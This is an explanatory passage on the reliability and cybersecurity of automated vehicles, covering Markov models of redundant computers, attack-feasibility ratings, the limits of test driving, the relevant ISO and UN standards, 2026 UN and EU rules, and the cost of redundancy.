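A Markov model shows how long the car keeps driving after a first failure, which a basic fault tree does not. It lists the states the system can be in and the rates at which the system moves between them. Three computers that each fail at a rate *λ* go from "three working" to "two working" at a rate of 3*λ*, because any of them can fail first. They then go to "one working", where voting is no longer possible, at a rate of 2*λ*. A repair moves the system back. In the model, the next step can depend only on the current state, which suits constant failure rates but not parts that wear out.

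If the car spends an average of *T* hours with two working computers before it stops or gets a repair, and *T* is short, the system fails at a rate of about

3*λ* × 2*λT* = 6*λ*²*T*.

With *λ* = 10⁻⁴ per hour, a car that drives on for 100 hours after a fault, until its next workshop visit, loses the function at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the car pulls over within a minute, the rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but it has to stop about every 3,300 hours.

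### Comparing redundant architectures

Julitz and colleagues used such a model to compare architectures for automated driving. Their basic unit is a microcontroller with its own power supply and watchdog. One design puts four of these units in a single ECU. Three process data from a camera, a radar and a lidar, and the fourth votes on their results. Another has two separate fail-safe ECUs, either of which can take over from the other.

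The model counts the working sensors and the working microcontrollers, so three of each give 16 possible states. Julitz and colleagues assumed failure rates of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a sensor and 10⁻⁴ for a microcontroller, and no repairs. They published the results as curves. Their equations and rates give the following chances that a system is still working:

| Sensors needed | Microcontrollers needed | After 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
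|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 89.6% | 33.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 95.2% | 14.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 97.4% | 29.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 99.7% | 45.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 74.7% |

The last design survives best, but Julitz and colleagues reject it because it may end up relying on a single unit, with no other results to check it against. They prefer a design that needs two of four microcontrollers to work, which carmakers discuss less often than two of three. The system becomes less reliable than one without redundancy after about 8,100 hours with two of three, and after about 16,000 hours with two of four. They leave open whether the gain justifies the extra hardware.

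The model does not account for tied votes in the preferred design, which occur when two microcontrollers send one steering angle and the other two send another. Two working microcontrollers out of four are enough only if the failed ones stop sending values or some other mechanism identifies them. If an intruder made the failed ones send false values, the car would need three of four to work correctly, which is less reliable in this model than needing two of three.

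The model also has no separate term for the voting unit. If that unit failed as often as the others and the car could not drive without it, the two-of-three system would have an 88.2 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 hours, slightly worse than a single microcontroller and sensor. Julitz and colleagues say that several ECUs withstand common causes better than one, but their calculation treats all failures as independent, so that advantage cannot appear in the results. They also conclude that it hardly matters whether a car has two or three sensors. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that sensors fail a tenth as often as microcontrollers.

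### Why an attack has no failure rate

All these calculations need *λ*, which engineers can estimate because similar chips fail at a fairly steady rate. A vulnerability has no such rate, because it may do no harm for years until someone finds it, and that person can then exploit it at any time.

How often an exploit causes harm depends on what the attacker wants. A thief wants a car that unlocks and drives normally. An extortionist may want to stop a whole fleet, and a hostile state might keep the same exploit unused until a crisis.

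In the Markov model, after one of the three computers fails, a second fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. An attacker with an exploit that works on all three might need one second to compromise the next computer, which is equivalent to a rate of 3,600 per hour, or 18 million times as high. The state diagram is still correct, and engineers can use it to see which combinations of failures are dangerous, but nobody can justify a specific rate for the transitions an attacker causes.

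### Effort, feasibility ratings and stated limits

One substitute is to estimate how much work an attack takes. Security engineers do this with attack trees, which look like fault trees but need different arithmetic. An attacker has to complete every branch under an AND gate, so the efforts are added, but needs only the easiest branch under an OR gate, so only the smallest effort counts.

Suppose three computers run different steering programs that would take 20, 30 and 60 days to break. An attacker who must break a majority needs 50 days. If all three computers ran the 20-day program, the attacker would need only 20 days and a few minutes. If the attacker can steal the update key in 25 days, defeating the three different programs takes only 25 days. Attack trees are good for finding such shortcuts. But the time estimates are weak because they are based on the experience of particular testers,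 and a second attacker who downloads the first one's tool needs almost no time.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, uses a related idea called attack feasibility. In one method, analysts give points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and inside knowledge it requires, the access to the car, and the equipment. On an example scale in the standard, an attack that needs up to six months (17 points), an expert (6), restricted documents (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 31, and anything from 25 up counts as "very low" feasibility. If someone then publishes a working tool, a proficient amateur (3) with the same access may need less than a day and only standard equipment. The score drops to 4, which counts as "high" feasibility, even though the car hasn't changed.

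Combining the feasibility of an attack with the severity of its damage helps analysts decide which risks to treat first, but the ratings are not probabilities. Analysts have no sound way to convert a feasibility rating of "very low" into failures per hour and add it to the 10⁻⁸ from a hardware calculation.

Designers of Byzantine agreement and proactive recovery state a limit, such as at most one compromised replica among four, and prove without relying on probabilities that the system works within it. The proof does not show that attackers will stay within the limit. That requires separate evidence, such as counts of vulnerabilities that the replicas share. Because the limit is explicit, an assessor can ask what the car does when a second replica is compromised.

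Manufacturers also hire testers to break into their cars. A break-in reveals a flaw, but four weeks of failed attempts show only that this team could not get in within that time.

### Why test driving is not enough

It may seem simpler to drive the car and count failures. If a car fails at a constant rate *λ*, the chance that it completes *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*λT*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than *λ*, the tester needs enough hours to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

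*T* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without a failure. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need about 34 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would reach the required 300 million hours in 300 days, but it would be carrying passengers, and the manufacturer could not change the software during that time. An update can introduce new faults, so strictly speaking the count starts again after each one. With monthly updates, the fleet could support a claim of about 10⁻⁷, which is ten times weaker.

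Testers can learn more from each hour of testing by counting near misses, which are far more common than collisions. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport ministry, recommends recording cases in which the car failed to detect a pedestrian who happened not to step into its path.

Another approach combines evidence from driving with what engineers already know. At a workshop held by IFIP Working Group 10.4 (2021), one speaker proposed conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a cautious prior belief and raises confidence as operation without mishaps accumulates. In a simplified example, engineers are 90 per cent sure from design and analysis that the failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and think that otherwise it is 10⁻⁶. After 3 million hours without a failure, they can be 99.4 per cent sure of the lower rate. If the alternative is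 10⁻⁷, the same driving raises their confidence only to 92 per cent. Because the result depends on the prior, the choice of prior has to be justified.

None of this evidence applies to attacks. Three hundred million hours without incident are good evidence about faults caused by neutrons and solder joints, because the hardware was exposed to these causes the whole time. If nobody tried to break in during those hours, they provide no evidence about whether a break-in would succeed.

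### What the standards require

Since neither calculation nor driving settles the matter, the standards mostly tell manufacturers what to analyse and document.

| Document | Causes of harm | Main duty | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in electrical and electronic systems | grade hazards by ASIL, develop to matching strictness and meet hardware targets | second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | behaviour that is dangerous without any fault, and foreseeable misuse | look for the situations that trigger it and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | first full standard, 2022 |
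| ISO/SAE 21434 | attacks | analyse threats and manage the risks throughout the vehicle's life | first, 2021 |
| UL 4600 | anything that makes an autonomous product unsafe | write a safety case and have it assessed independently | third, 2023 |
| UN Regulation 155 | attacks | obtain a certificate for the company's cybersecurity management, then approval for each vehicle type | in force since 2021 |

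When a neural network misses a pedestrian, the standard that applies depends on the cause. ISO 21448 applies if the network wasn't good enough at detecting pedestrians, ISO 26262 if a bit flip caused the miss, and ISO/SAE 21434 if someone printed a pattern to deceive the network. UL 4600 requires one safety argument that covers all three causes. It sets no minimum performance for the car, but lists many topics that the argument must address.

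UN Regulation 155 is the only one of the five that is itself law, in the countries that apply it. It leaves the choice of most protective measures to the manufacturer, so authorities could judge similar cars differently. To limit this, an authority must upload information on its assessment at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and its counterparts abroad can comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation.

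Safety and security teams that work separately can each produce a correct analysis and still leave a dangerous gap. The safety team knows that an unwanted steering movement at 130 km/h can kill, and the security team needs that finding to rate the damage from a forged steering command. Likewise, the safety team may claim that two computers are independent when the security team knows that both accept updates signed with the same key.

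Protective reactions need a joint analysis too. A steering motor that discards every message without a valid authentication code blocks forged messages. But if a memory fault damages the stored key, the motor also discards genuine messages, and the security measure causes a loss of steering. Patches create a similar conflict. If repeating the safety tests takes three months, a known vulnerability stays open for that time, but a patch released the next day may introduce a new fault.

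The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety and cybersecurity, but does not prescribe a common method. HORIBA MIRA recommends a single safety case that covers faults, performance limits and cybersecurity. For wireless data, it recommends that the car must stay safe when signals are lost or corrupted, whether by accident or malice. This is easier to test than resistance to a particular attack, since a tester can cut or falsify the signal.

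### UN and EU rules in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, monitor and report how the cars perform on the road, and fit them with a recorder for safety-relevant data.

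The rules give authorities few measurable limits. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This is a reasonable choice, given how many hours a test of 10⁻⁸ would take, but it shifts much of the burden of judging safety to the people who read the safety case. In September 2026, the experts were still revising the guidance on how to interpret the rules.

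The binding regulation, draft Regulation 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. A parallel text with much the same duties, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), serves countries such as the United States that do not use this system of approvals. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed both texts as a beginning but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

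The EU's cap on registrations stopped applying to automated valet parking on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The cap still applies to other uses.

Permission to operate is still largely a national matter. In November 2026, three committees of the European Parliament backed common minimum requirements and mutual recognition of national authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reports that Parliament was due to vote in December on whether to open negotiations with the governments, so the proposal is not yet law. At a meeting on 30 November, seven governments, including those of Spain and the Netherlands, asked the Commission for common rules, according to the Albanian report *Shtatë vende të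 BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome*. The meeting produced no binding measure.

Dawn.fi's *Komissiolta kova tavoite* (2026) reports that the Commission wants selected cities to run at least 100 self-driving vehicles each by 2030. A hundred vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would collect about 365,000 hours a year, roughly a thousandth of what a claim of 10⁻⁸ requires.

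### The IFIP workshops and the cars now on the road

The 2021 workshop debated whether level 3 vehicles "cannot be made acceptably safe with current technology and practices". The closing slides tend to support that claim but record no vote. Missy Cummings had tested how well three Tesla Model 3 cars alert distracted drivers, and her results contradicted Tesla's claim that driving on Autopilot is safer. Another participant pointed to aviation, where many accidents happened while people and automation shared control, most recently with the Boeing 737 MAX. Level 3 also depends on a handover between automation and driver. One rapporteur asked whether anyone who could build a car that reliably recognises when to hand over would already have built a level 5 car.

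In the closing talk, the workshop's chair, Jay Lala, said that engineers had known for over 40 years how to build fault-tolerant systems, but did not know "to the same degree" how to build intrusion-tolerant ones. He also thought machine learning was not yet ready for safety-critical use.

The group's next meeting addressed safety against attackers, for which the evidence was weaker. According to IFIP Working Group 10.4's *The Second IFIP Workshop on Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security (IVDS)* (2022), it covered how safety-critical functions, from sensors to brakes, can survive cyber attacks. The organisers asked for new architectures, quantitative measures of survivability and ways to verify them. The project ended in 2024, and its white paper lists such measures as an open question.

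Germany approved a level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz before this question was answered. The approval came in December 2021, eleven months after the first workshop, and covered only motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. That fits a comment in the IFIP Working Group 10.4 slides that deployment seemed tolerable only because manufacturers limited where the cars drive. Such a limited approval does not refute the workshop's doubts about level 3 in general.

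Level 4 robotaxis provide more data. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with the crash records of human drivers in the same areas, and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The company studied its own cars, but the difference is large enough to be good evidence about injuries, and the fleet has driven much further since. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 56.7 million miles take about 2.8 million hours, less than a hundredth of the 3 × 10⁸ needed for a claim of 10⁻⁸. The figures are weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers in the United States cause little more than one death per 100 million miles, so even an average human fleet would probably have caused no more than one over that distance.

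They also do not contradict the workshop's view of level 3, because a robotaxi has no driver to hand control to. They contain almost no information about intrusions, and a car that avoids pedestrians better than a human does may still be easy to break into.

### What redundancy costs

Lala also thought that affordable control systems that stay safe without simply stopping were technically feasible, and that the obstacle was the industry's reluctance to adopt them. He expected adoption to require pressure from regulators and customers or, as a last resort, accidents and lawsuits. He worked for the defence company Raytheon, where a spare computer is a small part of the total cost. Carmakers worry about much smaller sums, such as the few hundred dollars for a bus guardian.

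If an extra computer costs 1,000 dollars and the car drives for 10,000 hours, the computer costs 10 cents per hour of driving. If society is willing to spend 10 million dollars to prevent a death, the order of magnitude that US regulators use, the computer is worth its cost if it prevents at least roughly one death per 10⁸ hours. In a robotaxi that runs for 50,000 hours, one death per 5 × 10⁸ hours is enough, so redundancy is easier to justify in robotaxis than in private cars. The same calculation can't be done for protection against attacks, because nobody knows how many deaths the extra computer would prevent.

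In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) propose to save money by fitting a car's redundancy to its operational design domain. A cheaper design is eligible only if it first passes a safety check, so no saving can make up for a missing capability. They tried the method on a hypothetical level 4 car with 18 elements: eight sensors, two computers, two network paths, two power supplies and four actuators.

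Each sensor has a score for each task, and the score drops in bad conditions. In fog, for instance, cameras keep 45 per cent of their performance and radars 90 per cent. The check leaves out failed parts and tests whether enough capability remains, both overall and in each direction around the car. The required amount depends on what the car must do next. Perception must keep 70 per cent of its reference performance for the car to drive on, but only 50 per cent for it to stop.

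The original car failed this check in six cases. The worst was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The car passed under only 4 of 32 possible policies, all of which made it stop after more kinds of sensor failure. Even under those policies, the rear camera was the only part that the designers could simply remove. Merging sensors of the same kind gave the designers more options. The cheapest design combined the rear lidar with the front one and cut lifetime costs by 5.55 per cent. It remained cheaper than the original in all 5,000 variations of the cost assumptions, though in one by only 0.75 per cent.

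Ferreira and Fallahi stress that all their inputs are synthetic and that nobody should apply the savings to real cars. Their cost model also leaves out towing, interrupted trips and idle vehicles, which matters because the cheapest design requires the car to stop after four of the five kinds of sensor fault. A few extra roadside recoveries in a car's life could use up a saving of 5 per cent. The study covers only accidental faults, and an attacker who can blind one sensor could halt such a car more easily.
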